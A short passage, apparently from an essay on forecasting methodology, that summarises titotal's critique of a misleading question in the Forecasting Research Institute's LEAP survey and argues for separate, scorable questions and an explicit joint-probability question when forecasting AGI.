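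Each extra question can also cause new confusion. titotal argues in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that a long question to the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel probably misled people about what they were forecasting. The institute corrected the wording of its report but maintained that the main findings stood. titotal recommended asking directly how likely the progress was, and asking separate questions that could be scored, so that readers could tell beliefs about AI from beliefs about the panel's accuracy.

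Separate forecasts also aren't enough to calculate the probability of a yes on all three questions, because the outcomes aren't independent. Anyone who thinks AGI requires all three should ask for that probability in a fourth question, and state the requirement before the first result comes in.
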